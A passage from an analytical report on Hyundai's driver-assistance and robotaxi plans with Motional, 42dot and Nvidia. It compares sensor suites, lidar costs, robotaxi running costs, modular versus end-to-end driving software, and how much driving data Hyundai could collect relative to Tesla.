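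| 42dot's Ioniq 6 test car | 8 | 1 | 0 | None reported |
| 42dot's Ioniq 5 data-collection car | Up to 12 | Up to 5 | 1 | Up to 12 |
| Hyundai's Hyperion 10 cars, from 2028 | Some, number unknown | 1 | 0 at first | Some, number unknown |

The Ioniq 6 looks much like a production car, with the camera lenses tucked into the bumpers, windscreen and boot. Eight cameras cover the road and a ninth monitors the driver, because a Level 2++ car, unlike a robotaxi, depends on a driver.

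The full Hyperion 10 design that Nvidia announced in October 2025 has 14 cameras, nine radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a lidar. Hyundai is therefore leaving out parts that the design allows for, and could add a lidar to a later model.

### What each sensor adds and how it fails

Take the unprotected left turn again, this time at dusk, with a motorcycle approaching.

Cameras are the only sensors on the car that can tell a red light from a green one or read a sign. Motional (2023) also uses high-resolution cameras to distinguish objects in the car's path from the background. But a camera records a flat image, so the software has to use clues such as the motorcycle's size and movement to estimate how far away it is. Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, told Korea JoongAng Daily that cameras are not very good at this. Darkness, low sun and dirt on the lens make it harder.

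Radar sends out radio waves and times their reflections. It works in the dark and through fog, smoke and dust. An approaching object, such as a motorcycle, also changes the frequency of the reflected waves, so radar can measure its approach speed directly. A camera system has to compare several images to do this. Major (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Radars as Robotaxis Mature*, gives unprotected left turns as an example of a manoeuvre that needs this information immediately. Radar is weak on detail, so an ordinary car radar may fail to separate a pedestrian from the parked van beside them, and a metal plate in the road can look like an obstacle.

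Lidar measures distance and shape precisely, by day or night. This is especially useful when the camera software does not recognise something, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry, because lidar still detects a solid object in the lane. But rain, fog and dust scatter its laser pulses, and it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Its measurements also become sparser with distance. Major wrote in 2023 that lidar lost its advantage in detail beyond 150 metres, while radar kept working well past 200.

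Ultrasonic sensors use sound to detect kerbs, walls and bumpers within a few metres. They help with parking but would not detect the motorcycle in time.

In 2023 Motional was considering building a later robotaxi around radar, which costs much less than lidar. Major expected the total cost to fall even with more radars on each car. Tesla relies on cameras for its robotaxis. Motional chose five lidars for its current car based on its judgement about safety and the technology it had when it designed the car, and a later Level 4 car may need fewer.

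### Why a car without a driver needs more backups

Redundancy means a car has another way to do a job if one part fails. If the robotaxi's long-range lidar breaks, for example, Major says the car can still operate safely with its short-range lidars, radars and cameras.

The mechanical parts need backups as well. In most cars, the driver is the backup. If the power-steering motor stops, the driver can still turn the wheel by pulling harder, and if the driver-assistance computer crashes, they can still press the brake pedal. A driverless car has nobody to do either, so it needs a second means of steering and braking that software can operate, a separate power supply for it, and another computer that can stop the car if the main one fails.

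Motional's car has backups for navigation, steering, braking and power, according to the company's 2021 announcement. Hyundai Motor Group also lists communications. Remote staff need a connection to help a stopped car, though losing it would not normally cause a crash.

A made-up example shows how much a backup can help. Suppose a brake controller fails once every 10,000 hours, and 50 taxis each drive 3,500 hours a year. The fleet would average 17.5 failures a year, any of which could leave a moving taxi without brakes. If each taxi had a second controller with the same failure rate, and the two failed independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour would be 1 in 100 million. That would happen in this fleet about once in 570 years.

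It is hard to ensure that the two controllers fail independently. If only 1% of failures disable both together, perhaps because they share a faulty cable, a taxi somewhere in the fleet will lose all braking about once every six years. That is far less often than 17.5 times a year, but 100 times as often as calculated for independent failures. Sensors can also fail together. Low sun that blinds one forward camera will probably blind the camera next to it, so a radar or lidar is often a better backup than another camera.

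A supervising driver is a good backup if the computer crashes, but a poorer one if the cameras can't see well, because fog, glare and darkness affect human eyes too. That is a reason to put radar in a Level 2++ car even though the driver is watching the road.

Park Min-woo, who runs Hyundai's personal-car programme, gives redundancy as the reason Hyundai is considering lidar for Level 3. "If one sensor fails, others must be able to maintain safe operation," he said at the press day. At Level 3, the driver may be reading when a sensor fails. If the driver needs ten seconds to understand the traffic and take over, a car travelling at 60 mph will cover almost 270 metres in that time, and the remaining sensors must still detect the road.

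Taken literally, Park's principle also applies to Level 2++. Hyundai can leave lidar out of those cars only because it counts the driver as part of the safety system, and the driver may not be paying attention.

### What lidar costs now

An unnamed industry insider told The Korea Daily that high-performance lidar has become much cheaper but still costs "millions of won". Two million won is about $1,400 at an assumed rate of 1,450 won to the dollar, so Motional's five lidars would cost at least $7,000 together.

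The biggest supplier, the Chinese company Hesai, charges far less for the lidars it sells to ordinary carmakers. It earned 978 million yuan from its lidar business in the third quarter of 2026 and shipped about 729,700 units, according to *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026). That works out to about 1,340 yuan each. At the exchange rate in Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that is $200, or roughly 290,000 won.

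This average is imperfect because about one unit in eight went to robots instead of cars, and Hesai sells both basic and advanced models. But other figures support it. In *HSAI Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Hesai put the lidar in a car with a single unit at about $200. Longport's investment analysis, *HSAI*, estimates about 1,000 yuan ($150) for Hesai's main model for ordinary cars. Hesai's lidar business made an operating profit of 145 million yuan in the quarter, so the company is not selling below cost to win customers.

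Chinese carmakers now fit lidar to cheap cars. Hesai said in *HSAI Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that its lidar had reached Leapmotor models priced below 100,000 yuan, about $15,000. It has since won an order from Wuling for a high-volume model. Longport describes lidar as optional on some cars in this price range.

A car with several lidars no longer has to sell at a luxury price either. Hesai (2026) reports that Li Auto's L6, which sells for around 250,000 yuan ($37,000), can have up to four. For Level 3 cars with three to six lidars, Hesai puts the price of the whole set at about $350 in simple versions and $500 to $1,000 in advanced ones. Even the most expensive of these sets costs less than a single lidar at the price the insider gave.

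The insider may have had different products in mind. A robotaxi's main lidar often has to cover a wider area in more detail than one that helps a driver on a highway, and suppliers make far fewer robotaxi lidars. Hesai had 62% of the robotaxi lidar market in 2025, but its average price mostly reflects lidars for ordinary cars. Hyundai might also pay more to avoid a Chinese supplier for cars it sells in the United States, where the Defense Department put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies in 2024. The sensor's price excludes the wiring, the cleaning system, the bodywork changes and the computing power needed to process its data.

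So "millions of won" is out of date as a general price for car lidar in late 2026, though it may still be right for some robotaxi lidars. A $200 lidar is under half a percent of the price of a $45,000 car. Hyundai still has reasons to leave it out. Lidars for 500,000 cars would cost $100 million before installation, and a team that trains its model on cameras and radar would have to adapt the model to use lidar. But Hyundai could afford one in each car if it thought the Level 2++ system needed it.

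### The cost of the equipment per mile

Motional does not appear to have published the cost of its robotaxi, and other companies' prices are a rough guide at best. When Baidu, the Chinese internet company, unveiled its Apollo RT6 robotaxi in 2022, it put the cost at 250,000 yuan, then about $37,000. The vehicle had 38 sensors, eight of them lidars. Baidu designed it for cheap production in China, so an Ioniq 5 with Motional's equipment could easily cost more.

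For comparing a taxi with a personal car, an assumed figure is enough. The cost of the extra equipment per mile is

cost per mile = added hardware cost / (miles per year × years of service).

Suppose a taxi drives 50,000 miles a year for four years, or 200,000 miles in total, and a family car drives 12,000 miles a year for eight years, or 96,000 miles. The table applies the formula to an illustrative $20,000 for all the equipment that turns the car into a robotaxi, and to Hesai's figures for lidar alone.

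| Equipment | Taxi, per mile | Family car, per mile | Share of a $45,000 car's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full robotaxi equipment, $20,000 | $0.10 | $0.21 | 44% |
| Advanced set of lidars, $1,000 | $0.005 | $0.01 | 2% |
| One lidar, $200 | $0.001 | $0.002 | 0.4% |

The taxi's advantage per mile is only about two to one, but it grows if the family uses the system just some of the time. If the system drives 3,000 miles a year, the $20,000 works out at $0.83 a mile, about eight times the taxi's figure.

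How buyers pay for the equipment matters more than its cost per mile. A taxi company can recover $20,000 from thousands of fares, but a family has to pay or borrow the money before driving the car. The problem is worse for cheaper cars. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Ford is aiming a hands-free driving system at an electric pickup priced at $28,350. Equipment costing $20,000 would add 71% to that price.

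Families also get much less for the money than taxi operators do. The equipment in a taxi replaces a paid driver, while the owner of a Level 2++ car still has to sit at the wheel and watch the road. Very few buyers would pay $20,000 for that, though they might if the car let them sleep on the way to work.

These costs explain why Hyundai would not sell Motional's hardware in a family car, but they have little to do with the 2028 date, because Hyundai never needed that hardware for Level 2++. The first Nvidia-based cars will use cameras, ultrasonic sensors and a radar, which carmakers have fitted to mass-market cars for years. They also need a powerful computer, but Tesla already sells cars with one. If Hyundai had finished the software in 2026, sensor prices would not have kept the cars off the market.

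### The driver's pay and the other running costs

Removing the driver saves Motional less than everything a driver is paid, because an Uber driver normally also supplies the car, pays for fuel or charging, cleans the back seat and takes the car to the garage. Motional has to do all of this itself or pay someone to do it. The saving is therefore best measured by what a driver has left after paying for the car.

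Motional and Uber do not appear to have published the costs of their service, so the figures below are mostly assumptions. The taxi works ten hours a day, as Motional's taxis do now, 350 days a year, and drives 50,000 miles in that year. The driver it replaces would have kept $15 an hour, and a remote employee costs $30 an hour.

| Item | Per taxi per year | Per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay saved | $52,500 | $1.05 |
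| Equipment, $20,000 over four years | $5,000 | $0.10 |
| Depot, cleaning and inspections, $40 a day | $14,000 | $0.28 |
| Remote staff, one for every 3 taxis | $35,000 | $0.70 |
| Remote staff, one for every 20 taxis | $5,250 | $0.11 |

With one remote employee for every three taxis, the new costs come to $54,000, and Motional would have been slightly better off with a driver. With one for every 20, the costs fall to $24,250 and Motional saves about $28,000 a year per taxi.

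One remote employee for every three taxis is close to Motional's ratio in January 2026, when about 20 people in its control centre monitored the 50 to 65 cars it ran each day. Those were test cars with safety operators on board. The company may need fewer people per car now, or it could need more at first because nobody in the car can deal with a problem. Either way, staffing affects costs more than sensors do in this example. Halving the price of the equipment saves $2,500 a year, while having each remote employee cover 20 taxis instead of three saves nearly $30,000.

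Motional's plan for faster growth nonetheless depends on cheaper hardware. The simplest explanation is that its equipment costs much more than $20,000. At $100,000, the equipment would cost $0.50 a mile, and making it cheaper would be nearly as urgent as cutting staff. Hyundai already installs the equipment on its own assembly line, according to 中财网's *Motional AI加持现代制造 加速Robotaxi规模化* (2026). This should cost less than taking finished cars apart to add it.

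Fares also have to cover the miles driven empty. Suppose passengers pay $2.50 a mile, the taxi is empty for 40% of its miles, and Uber keeps a quarter of the fare. Motional then receives about $1.13 for each mile the taxi drives. With one remote employee for every three taxis, equipment, depot and staff cost $1.08 a mile, leaving less than five cents for the car itself, electricity and insurance. With one for every 20 taxis, about 64 cents are left. If the car cost $45,000 and lasted 200,000 miles, that would come to 23 cents a mile for the car alone.

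The cost of insurance is hard to estimate because insurers have very little data to price from on Motional's cars running without operators. They may charge a lot until they have more. If the cars prove much safer than human drivers, insurance could later become one of the savings.

None of these sums includes the cost of the engineers who write and test the software. If Motional spent $100 million a year on them, an invented but not excessive figure, that would be $2 million a year per taxi in a fleet of 50, or $10,000 in a fleet of 10,000.

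The ordinary fare that Nam reports for a driverless ride is therefore no evidence that Motional profits from it. Motional would struggle to charge more, because an Uber passenger can switch to a human driver at the same price. Competition may also push fares down. AiSeek reports that permits allow up to 7,000 robotaxis in the county that includes Las Vegas over the next 12 months, although observers do not expect that many.

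Motional's Major says the whole industry has yet to work out how to expand profitably, according to 中财网. In the meantime, Motional can limit any losses by running only a few taxis. Hyundai cannot do this with a model it plans to sell in the hundreds of thousands, because even a small loss on each car would soon add up to more than the cost of the whole Las Vegas service.

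## Driving software and the data it learns from

Unlike lidar, software costs almost nothing to copy once a company has written it. If Motional's driving software worked in a customer's car, Hyundai would need neither Nvidia's system in 2028 nor Atria AI in 2029. The Korea Daily contrasts end-to-end personal cars with rule-based robotaxis, which suggests that Motional's software would not work in a customer's car, but the same article adds that robotaxi companies have begun to use end-to-end methods too. Motional has adopted these methods enough to make the simple contrast misleading.

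### A double-parked car in a modular system

Suppose someone has double-parked a car on a two-way street in downtown Las Vegas, blocking most of the lane. A pedestrian stands half hidden behind it and may be about to cross. An automated car approaches at 25 mph.

A modular system deals with this in stages, and each stage passes its results to the next.

1. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects: a stationary car 30 metres ahead, and a pedestrian partly behind it. Tracking compares the list with earlier ones to work out how fast each object is moving.
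2. Prediction estimates what each object will do. The car will probably stay where it is. The pedestrian might have a 70% chance of waiting and a 30% chance of stepping out.
3. Planning chooses a path and a speed, such as stopping behind the parked car or going round it slowly.
4. Control converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

The detailed map helps the system locate the car precisely and gives the planner the lane edges, the centre line and the nearest crossing. A navigation map would contain little more than the street and where it leads. The hand-written rules are mainly for planning. For example, engineers might require the car to leave a metre of space beside a pedestrian, to stay on its own side of a solid centre line, and to treat a stationary vehicle as parked after ten seconds.

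This design is fairly easy to inspect. If the car passes too close to the pedestrian, engineers can check the output of each stage to see whether perception missed the person or planning left too little room.

*Technical Speaking* (Hu, 2025), an article by a Motional engineer, describes the drawbacks. Each stage passes on only the information that engineers chose to include. Perception may report "pedestrian, standing" but omit that the person is looking over their shoulder for a gap in the traffic. Errors also grow from stage to stage. If tracking misjudges the pedestrian's walking speed by half a metre per second, the predicted position is 1.5 metres out after three seconds, enough to place the person behind the parked car when they are actually in the taxi's path.

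The rules can also conflict with each other. To pass a double-parked car while leaving a metre beside a pedestrian, a self-driving car may have to cross a solid line, which another rule forbids, so it waits until the other driver comes back. Engineers can write an exception for double-parked cars, then another for a police officer waving traffic through, but each new rule may clash with the old ones. Hu says that as such systems grow, they become more brittle and harder to extend to new operating areas.

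Balajee Kannan, Motional's vice-president of autonomy, gave Tech Brew (2025) a similar example, in which a car needs to move into a left-turn lane but traffic has backed up. A rule-based planner keeps aiming for the same small gap and gets stuck if other cars fill it, while a learned planner can copy the human habit of moving over early. The robotaxi that waited behind a badly parked truck during Korea JoongAng Daily's ride in January may have had this problem or may have been properly cautious, and a passenger could not easily tell which.

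### The same scene in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model takes in the sensor data and produces a path. Engineers usually start by training it on recordings of human driving. A training program adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until the model's paths resemble the ones people drove. After training on enough recordings of double-parked cars, the model slows down, moves out and passes them, although nobody has written a definition of double parking. It can also use details an engineer might not have thought to include, such as a pedestrian's posture.

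The model has trouble with rare events. In nearly all the recordings the pedestrian stayed put, so a model that always drove past at 20 mph would match the human drivers nearly every time. Lee Ki-beom, a professor at Gachon University in South Korea, raised this weakness at a forum on the Gwangju trial in August 2026. Lee also warned that incomplete data, such as images of faded lane markings, can lead a model to learn the wrong behaviour as correct, 설 reported.

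Hu describes another weakness of learned planners. They train on recordings of good drivers, which mostly contain situations that good drivers get into. If the model steers 20 centimetres further left than a person would, its next view of the road is slightly unfamiliar, so its next error may be larger. A model can therefore score well on recordings and still drift out of its lane when it controls a real car.

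Mistakes are also harder to diagnose. A pure end-to-end model doesn't have to produce a list of objects, so if the car drives too close to a pedestrian, engineers may not know whether the model detected them. They can retrain it on more examples, but that may change how the car behaves in other situations.

One remedy is to have simple rules check the path a model proposes. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested such a system on real city streets, with a rule-based layer as a fallback for the learned planner. Developers were therefore combining rules and learning years before Motional rebuilt its software.

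### What Motional changed after 2024

Motional's older software already used a good deal of machine learning. According to *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* (Major, 2025), the problem was that companies like Motional used many specialised models, which made their software complex and expensive to extend. In each new city, engineers had to collect data for every model, develop and test it again, and fix its unusual failures. Thirty models in ten cities would require 300 rounds of this work.

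The new planner that Hu describes combines prediction and planning. An encoder first turns the road users and the map into a compact numerical description of the scene. A generator then proposes a small set of paths, and a conventional optimisation program adds more. Finally, a ranker scores every path for safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving. The candidates behind the double-parked car might include stopping, edging out for a better view, going round at 8 mph and going round at 20 mph. Because the planner produces several paths, engineers can inspect the rejected ones as well as the chosen one.

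To prevent drift, Motional trains the planner in a simulation that runs for many steps, so it has to recover from its own errors. A naive version of this takes more than ten times as much computing as ordinary training. Hu says Motional has since cut that by a factor of more than eight, which would bring it fairly close to the ordinary amount.

Motional also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and receives rewards for safe, comfortable and lawful behaviour and penalties for the opposite. Major (2025) reports in *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles* that this training covers billions of simulated miles. It supplements training on tens of millions of recorded scenarios and on smaller sets of rare situations that Motional's experts select.

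Engineers have to choose those sets carefully. Major says challenging situations make up less than 1% of driving, so engineers have to add extra ones. If they add too many pedestrians who suddenly step out, the taxi may brake for everyone standing near a kerb. If they add too few, it drives past the parked car without allowing for the chance that someone will step out. Major reports that larger and better datasets improved Motional's measures of comfort by nearly 50%, but gives no equivalent figure for safety.

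Motional aims to build what it calls large driving models, which are fewer and bigger than the specialised models and are meant to cope with new places after some extra training instead of redevelopment. Major does not want to go straight to a single end-to-end network because she thinks that approach produces an 80–90% solution, perhaps 95%, which is not good enough to remove the driver. She does not explain what the percentages measure, so they are better read as an opinion than as a test result. A company that has spent years on a staged system would also have an obvious reason to hold that opinion. Still, an occasional bad decision is far more dangerous in a car with nobody to correct it.

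The Las Vegas taxis probably still run on a series of learned stages, with a detailed map and some conventional code, rather than on one large network. Motional's 2026 self-assessment describes an onboard map and separate perception, prediction, planning and control. In January 2026, Hyundai described Motional as moving towards end-to-end planning, with large driving models as the eventual goal.

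Motional has also not proven that the new design makes expansion easier. Major told Tech Brew that if the next city has different traffic lights, Motional can collect some data and train the model on them. The company chose to test in Las Vegas for its modern grid of wide roads and in Pittsburgh for its narrow, winding streets, bridges and tunnels. Success in Pittsburgh would be good evidence for her claim, but Motional has so far opened a driverless service to the public only in Las Vegas.

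### The checks around the model

Motional's self-assessment describes automatic emergency braking as an independent system with its own sensors and control hardware. If a pedestrian steps out as the taxi goes around a parked car, this system can brake even when the planner does not react.

Emergency braking deals with collisions ahead, so it can't correct every bad plan. If the taxi has pulled out in front of an oncoming bus, braking may leave it stopped in the wrong lane. The planner still determines when the taxi pulls out.

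Two controllers also monitor the system for faults, and Motional says the response can range from a controlled stop to full braking. These monitors should detect a camera that has stopped working, but they are much less likely to detect when a working system has misjudged a pedestrian.

Besides road tests and simulations, Motional runs the software on the car's real hardware with simulated inputs before a release. In shadow mode, engineers give a new feature live road data and record what it would have done, without letting it steer.

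None of this fully explains a learned model's decisions. Russell Ong, who used to work at Zoox, told Tech Brew that the lack of a full explanation makes it harder to show publicly that such a system works properly. Motional reports that its researchers and colleagues at MIT have published a method called the Concept-Wrapper Network in *Nature* that makes such models easier to interpret.

The distinction between robotaxis that choose a path by rules and personal cars that use end-to-end models is therefore out of date. The larger difference is in how a bad choice is handled, which the maker of a Level 2++ car can partly leave to the driver.

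### Atria AI and its planned successor

Atria AI is closer to The Korea Daily's description of Level 2++ software. In 42dot's test car, it uses camera images and readings from one radar to determine the car's path and movement. It runs on a computer in the glove compartment. Engineers have about 20 of these cars, which they also use for other software.

The videos from the September press day included scenes much like the one in Las Vegas. 최 reported that the car slowed for a pedestrian walking towards it and left more room. Where vehicles at the roadside blocked the view, it slowed early for a vehicle pulling out. 42dot selected the footage, but 김 (2026), in *카메라 8개로 서울 도심 뚫었다…"자율주행 데이터, 5년 내 경쟁사 추월*, reports that the drives through rush-hour Gangnam and rainy Pangyo were single, unedited takes. These are better evidence than the ten short clips of difficult situations, because a company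 can repeat a short manoeuvre until it goes well, although even a long take could be the best of several attempts.

42dot is also developing a vision-language-action model (VLA), which combines camera images with reasoning in language to produce a driving action. Behind the double-parked car, it might reason that the hazard lights are on, the boot is open and someone is unloading shopping, so the parked car will stay there and the person may step sideways. It would then slow down and leave a wide gap. An ordinary end-to-end model might do the same, but without producing reasoning that an engineer could read.

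According to 김's account of the roadmap, road tests of the VLA are due to start in the second half of 2026. 42dot is developing it alongside the existing end-to-end model, which seems wise because reasoning takes computing time, and a car travelling at 25 mph covers 11 metres in a second. The written reasoning may also not reflect what actually produced the action, so engineers would have to test whether it does.

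### What Nvidia supplies

Nvidia, whose software Hyundai will use first, is also working on models that combine vision, language and action. Nvidia's *Model Development for Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles* describes how developers select useful driving data, generate artificial examples of rare events, train a reasoning model on both and refine it with reinforcement learning. The company's current open model, Alpamayo 2 Super, is for robotaxis and other automated vehicles.

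The press-day reports name Hyperion 10 as the basis for Hyundai's cars but do not name a driving model, so the 2028 cars may not use Alpamayo itself. Whichever model Nvidia supplies will already be trained, so Hyundai can sell cars without first collecting enough data to build a city-driving model from scratch.

### Can the two kinds of car share an AI model?

Korean researcher Jeon Byung-wook says Level 4 and Level 2++ systems can't share models because they use different sensors. That is a good argument against sharing model weights, but weights are only part of what Motional could give 42dot.

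| What Motional has | Could 42dot use it? |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training has adjusted | Only with substantial retraining while the sensors differ |
| Training methods, such as practice in simulation | Yes |
| Recordings of driving | Partly, because the cameras and their positions differ |
| Simulated scenes and tests | Mostly, after adapting them to the other car's sensors |
| Tools for finding and labelling useful data | Yes |

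A model trained with lidar has learned to use distances that Atria AI's test car cannot measure in the same way. If engineers removed the lidar data without retraining the model, it would probably drive worse than one trained without lidar. They could start from the old weights and train further, but that would take time and new tests.

Some parts of the software depend less on particular sensors. Motional's encoder works with road users and map features, so in principle it could accept a list of objects from a different set of cameras. But it also needs a detailed map, and owners may drive their cars where none is available.

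Data can move between robotaxis and personal cars more easily than driving software can. 42dot already uses data from collection cars with lidar to develop Atria AI, which drives a car without it. Lidar recordings can show engineers how far away a pedestrian was, which helps them train a model to judge distance from images. Motional has also shared data with outsiders without handing over its own model, by releasing an open dataset of rare situations for teaching driving models to reason.

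Jeon's claim is weakest as a prediction. Hyundai wants to extend Atria AI to Level 4 and planned to check a Level 4 version in Gwangju, and Tesla intends to use one system for both its products. Hyundai could add sensors and retrain the model, which would produce new weights but keep most of the methods, data and tools. That would fit a narrow reading of Jeon's words, but not the idea that the two kinds of car need separate development programmes. The mismatch Jeon describes will also shrink if Hyundai standardises sensors across its companies.

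### The stated plan to work with Motional

In January 2026, Hyundai said it was expanding cooperation between the AVP division, Motional and 42dot, and would fully connect their data and validation infrastructure. Motional would contribute its experience of running Level 4 cars and checking their safety, and 42dot would contribute its work on software-defined vehicles.

That plan covers data, testing and knowledge, which are easier to share than a driving model. It does not include putting Motional's driving model in Hyundai's personal cars. The closest hint is Hyundai Motor Group's interview *Laura Major, President and CEO of Motional* (2026), which mentions an opportunity to bring autonomy to personal vehicles but gives no product or date.

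Kwon Jung-hyun, who runs the centre that develops automated driving for Hyundai and Kia, described a related scheme called a "Data Union" at the September press day. Vehicles and organisations inside and outside the group would use standard sensors, so that engineers could train driving software on their combined recordings. Park Min-woo had said in June that a hub connecting partners' data was already complete, according to 설. The hub is probably only one part of the wider system, because Kwon was still describing that system as something Hyundai would build.

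Neither man said in the reported remarks that Atria AI already trains on Motional's recordings. The group is paying for two similar systems, as Motional and 42dot each have their own process for collecting data, finding rare cases and retraining models. This duplication was reasonable when Motional had a second owner and different software, but it is harder to justify now that Hyundai controls both companies and both are moving towards end-to-end models.

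### How Hyundai's data cycle works

Hyundai calls its process a "data flywheel", because each turn should make the next one more useful. The double-parked car shows how it works.

When a 42dot test car brakes much harder than it needs to, a recorder saves the 15 seconds before and after the event and sends them to a server over the mobile network. Engineers examine the recording to find out why the car slowed or which object it misjudged. About 40 other cars drive day and night to collect ordinary training data, including examples of roadworks, bad weather and badly parked vehicles.

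Jeong Seong-gyun, who leads the Atria group at 42dot, told journalists that about half of the collected data consists of similar scenes, such as driving straight ahead at a steady speed. More data of this kind adds very little, so 42dot uses hard-example mining, which automatically selects situations the model misinterpreted or had difficulty with and prioritizes them in training.

After training a new model, the engineers test it in simulation. A technique called 3D Gaussian splatting reconstructs a recorded street from a very large number of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. The simulation can then show the street from positions where the real car never was, for example when the new model stays further to the right than the old one did. Engineers can also repeat a dangerous scene many times without putting a pedestrian at risk.

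They then install the software in a test car and run a smoke test, a quick check that the functions start and communicate properly with the rest of the vehicle. If the software passes, the car returns to the road where the problem occurred. Teams in Korea and the United States hand work to each other so development continues around the clock.

Kwon says the speed of this cycle depends on the product of scale, quality, efficiency and operation, 최 reported, so a value near zero for any one of them stops the whole process. This is more a slogan than a formula, but the point is sensible, because engineers who can process only a tenth of their recordings would not benefit from having ten times as many.

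### Forty cars and 300,000 cars

Scale is where Hyundai is weakest. Each of the 40 collection cars gathers at least 80 hours of data a week, so in a year they record

40 × 80 × 52 = 166,400 hours.

At an assumed average of 30 km/h, that is about 5 million km. If half of it is routine, roughly 2.5 million km is left.

If Hyundai had 300,000 suitable customer cars on the road, about 4% of the group's annual sales, and each covered 15,000 km a year, together they would drive 4.5 billion km, 900 times as far as the collection cars. The collection cars would encounter a hazard that came up once every million km about five times a year, while the customer cars would encounter it 4,500 times. Five examples might all come from dry streets in daylight, but 4,500 would almost certainly include some at night, in rain and on unfamiliar kinds of road.

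The customers' cars would not supply 900 times as much footage, however, because sending every image from every camera would be far too expensive. Carmakers normally have their cars upload short clips instead. If each car sent one 30-second clip for every 1,000 km, Hyundai would receive 37,500 hours a year, less than a quarter of what its 40 collection cars record. The larger fleet is mainly useful for finding rare events, which works only if the onboard software can detect which 30 seconds are worth sending.

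A robotaxi fleet is somewhere between the two. Motional uploads all its trip data after each mission, which gives engineers the events that an automatic filter would miss. But its taxis repeatedly drive the same part of Las Vegas, so they are a poor source of data on Korean alleys or snowy German motorways.

### Cars that need data before they can supply it

Hyundai needs data from customers' cars to make Atria AI good enough to sell, but it cannot get much of that data until it has sold the cars. Tesla does not have this problem because it has been selling camera-equipped cars with some form of driver assistance for years.

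The Nvidia-based cars are supposed to solve this problem by supplying data before Atria AI goes on sale. If sales began in the second half of 2028 at a rate of 300,000 a year, the cars would cover about 560 million km in the first six months, allowing for the fact that most would be on the road for only part of that time. That is more than 100 times the distance the collection cars drive in a year. With a tenth of those sales, it would be about 11 times that distance.

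This can help the first version of Atria AI only so much, because engineers have to stop making major changes some time before production starts in 2029. The Level 2+ cars due in the first half of 2028 could supply data earlier if they have similar cameras. Even so, later versions of Atria AI will probably gain more than the first.

Even good data recorded while Nvidia's software is driving may not be the right data for Atria AI, because the owner's corrections reveal Nvidia's mistakes and Atria AI may make different ones. Hyundai could also run Atria AI in the same cars in shadow mode, where it doesn't control the car, and look for moments when Atria AI would have chosen a different path. This could perhaps use the computing power Hyundai is reserving for future updates. Owners would also have to agree to share recordings, and the rules on that vary by country.

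Government trials could also supply driving data. If 200 cars in Gwangju each drove 80 hours a week at the same average speed, they would cover about 25 million km a year, five times as much as the collection cars. A Korean government roadmap from August 2026 would increase the number in Gwangju to 1,000, add about 3,000 in four or five other cities, and put standardised data on a platform for companies to share. At the same hours and speed, 4,000 cars would cover 500 million km a year. The shared data would help Hyundai catch up with foreign companies but give it little advantage over other Korean developers.

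### Overtaking rivals by 2033

Kwon predicted that within five years of mass production getting properly under way, Hyundai could have more data than its competitors have accumulated. That means by 2033 if the count starts with the first Nvidia-based cars in 2028, or by 2034 if it starts with Atria AI's launch.

Tesla is the hardest competitor to catch. Its customers had driven more than 10 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) by 4 May 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). They were adding about 29 million miles a day in late April, double the rate at the start of the year. In July, Jin's *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают* (2026) cited Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt's figure of 13.7 billion miles a year, or about 37.5 million a day.

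Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in October. The number includes people who paid for the system outright. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that it follows the definition in chief executive Elon Musk's 2025 pay package. Dividing Merritt's annual mileage by this number gives about 7,900 miles per subscription, which is high but believable for people who use the system on most of their journeys.

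At these rates, Tesla's total will be around 18 billion miles at the end of 2026. If its customers then drive 13.7 billion miles every year, the total will reach about 114 billion by the end of 2033. If the annual figure grows by 30% a year instead, the total will reach about 259 billion.

The number of cars Hyundai would have to sell to catch up depends heavily on which miles count as data. The table shows the annual sales it would need, assuming it sells suitable cars at a constant rate from the end of 2028 to the end of 2033. One column counts every mile driven in those cars, at 9,300 miles (15,000 km) per car a year. The other counts only miles driven with the driving system on, at 3,000 per car a year.

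| Tesla total to match | Cars a year, counting all miles | Cars a year, counting system miles |
|---|---|---|
| 18 billion miles, its total at the end of 2026 | 150,000 | 480,000 |
| 114 billion, with no growth after 2026 | 1 million | 3 million |
| 259 billion, with 30% annual growth | 2.2 million | 6.9 million |

Kwon's forecast is quite realistic if it refers to the data that rivals have now, since fitting the system to 480,000 of the seven million or more vehicles the group sells each year is a reasonable ambition. The forecast is much less realistic if Hyundai has to pass the total that Tesla will have by then. Even if Tesla stopped growing, matching it would take three million cars a year from the start, counting the same kind of miles for both companies. Counting all of Hyundai's miles makes the task look easier, but that comparison favors Hyundai because Tesla can also collect data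 from cars when FSD is off.

Park's argument that Hyundai's factories will give it an advantage holds only in the long run. Hyundai can build far more cars than it has so far equipped to collect useful data, but Tesla keeps collecting more data while Hyundai prepares.

Distance is a crude measure of how useful driving data is. Kwon called scale mere potential and put more weight on finding the cases AI handles badly, and Major considers the design of the training data more important than its volume. Musk had said Tesla would need roughly 10 billion miles of data for safe unsupervised driving. Tesla passed that mark in May, but its customers still have to supervise their cars. By 2 December its robotaxis had driven 10 million miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether this included supervised driving.

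Motional started its driverless service after about 2.6 million miles (4.2 million km) of supervised testing on public roads. By the estimate above, 42dot's 40 collection cars cover more than that in a year. 42dot's data would not be enough to launch the same taxi, because Motional also had years of tests in Las Vegas and a car with many more sensors. But the comparison suggests that 42dot is short of data mainly because its software has to work almost anywhere. That shortage is a good reason for Atria AI to take until 2029, but it does little to explain the wait until 2028 for the cars that will use Nvidia's model.

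## Companies that took a different order

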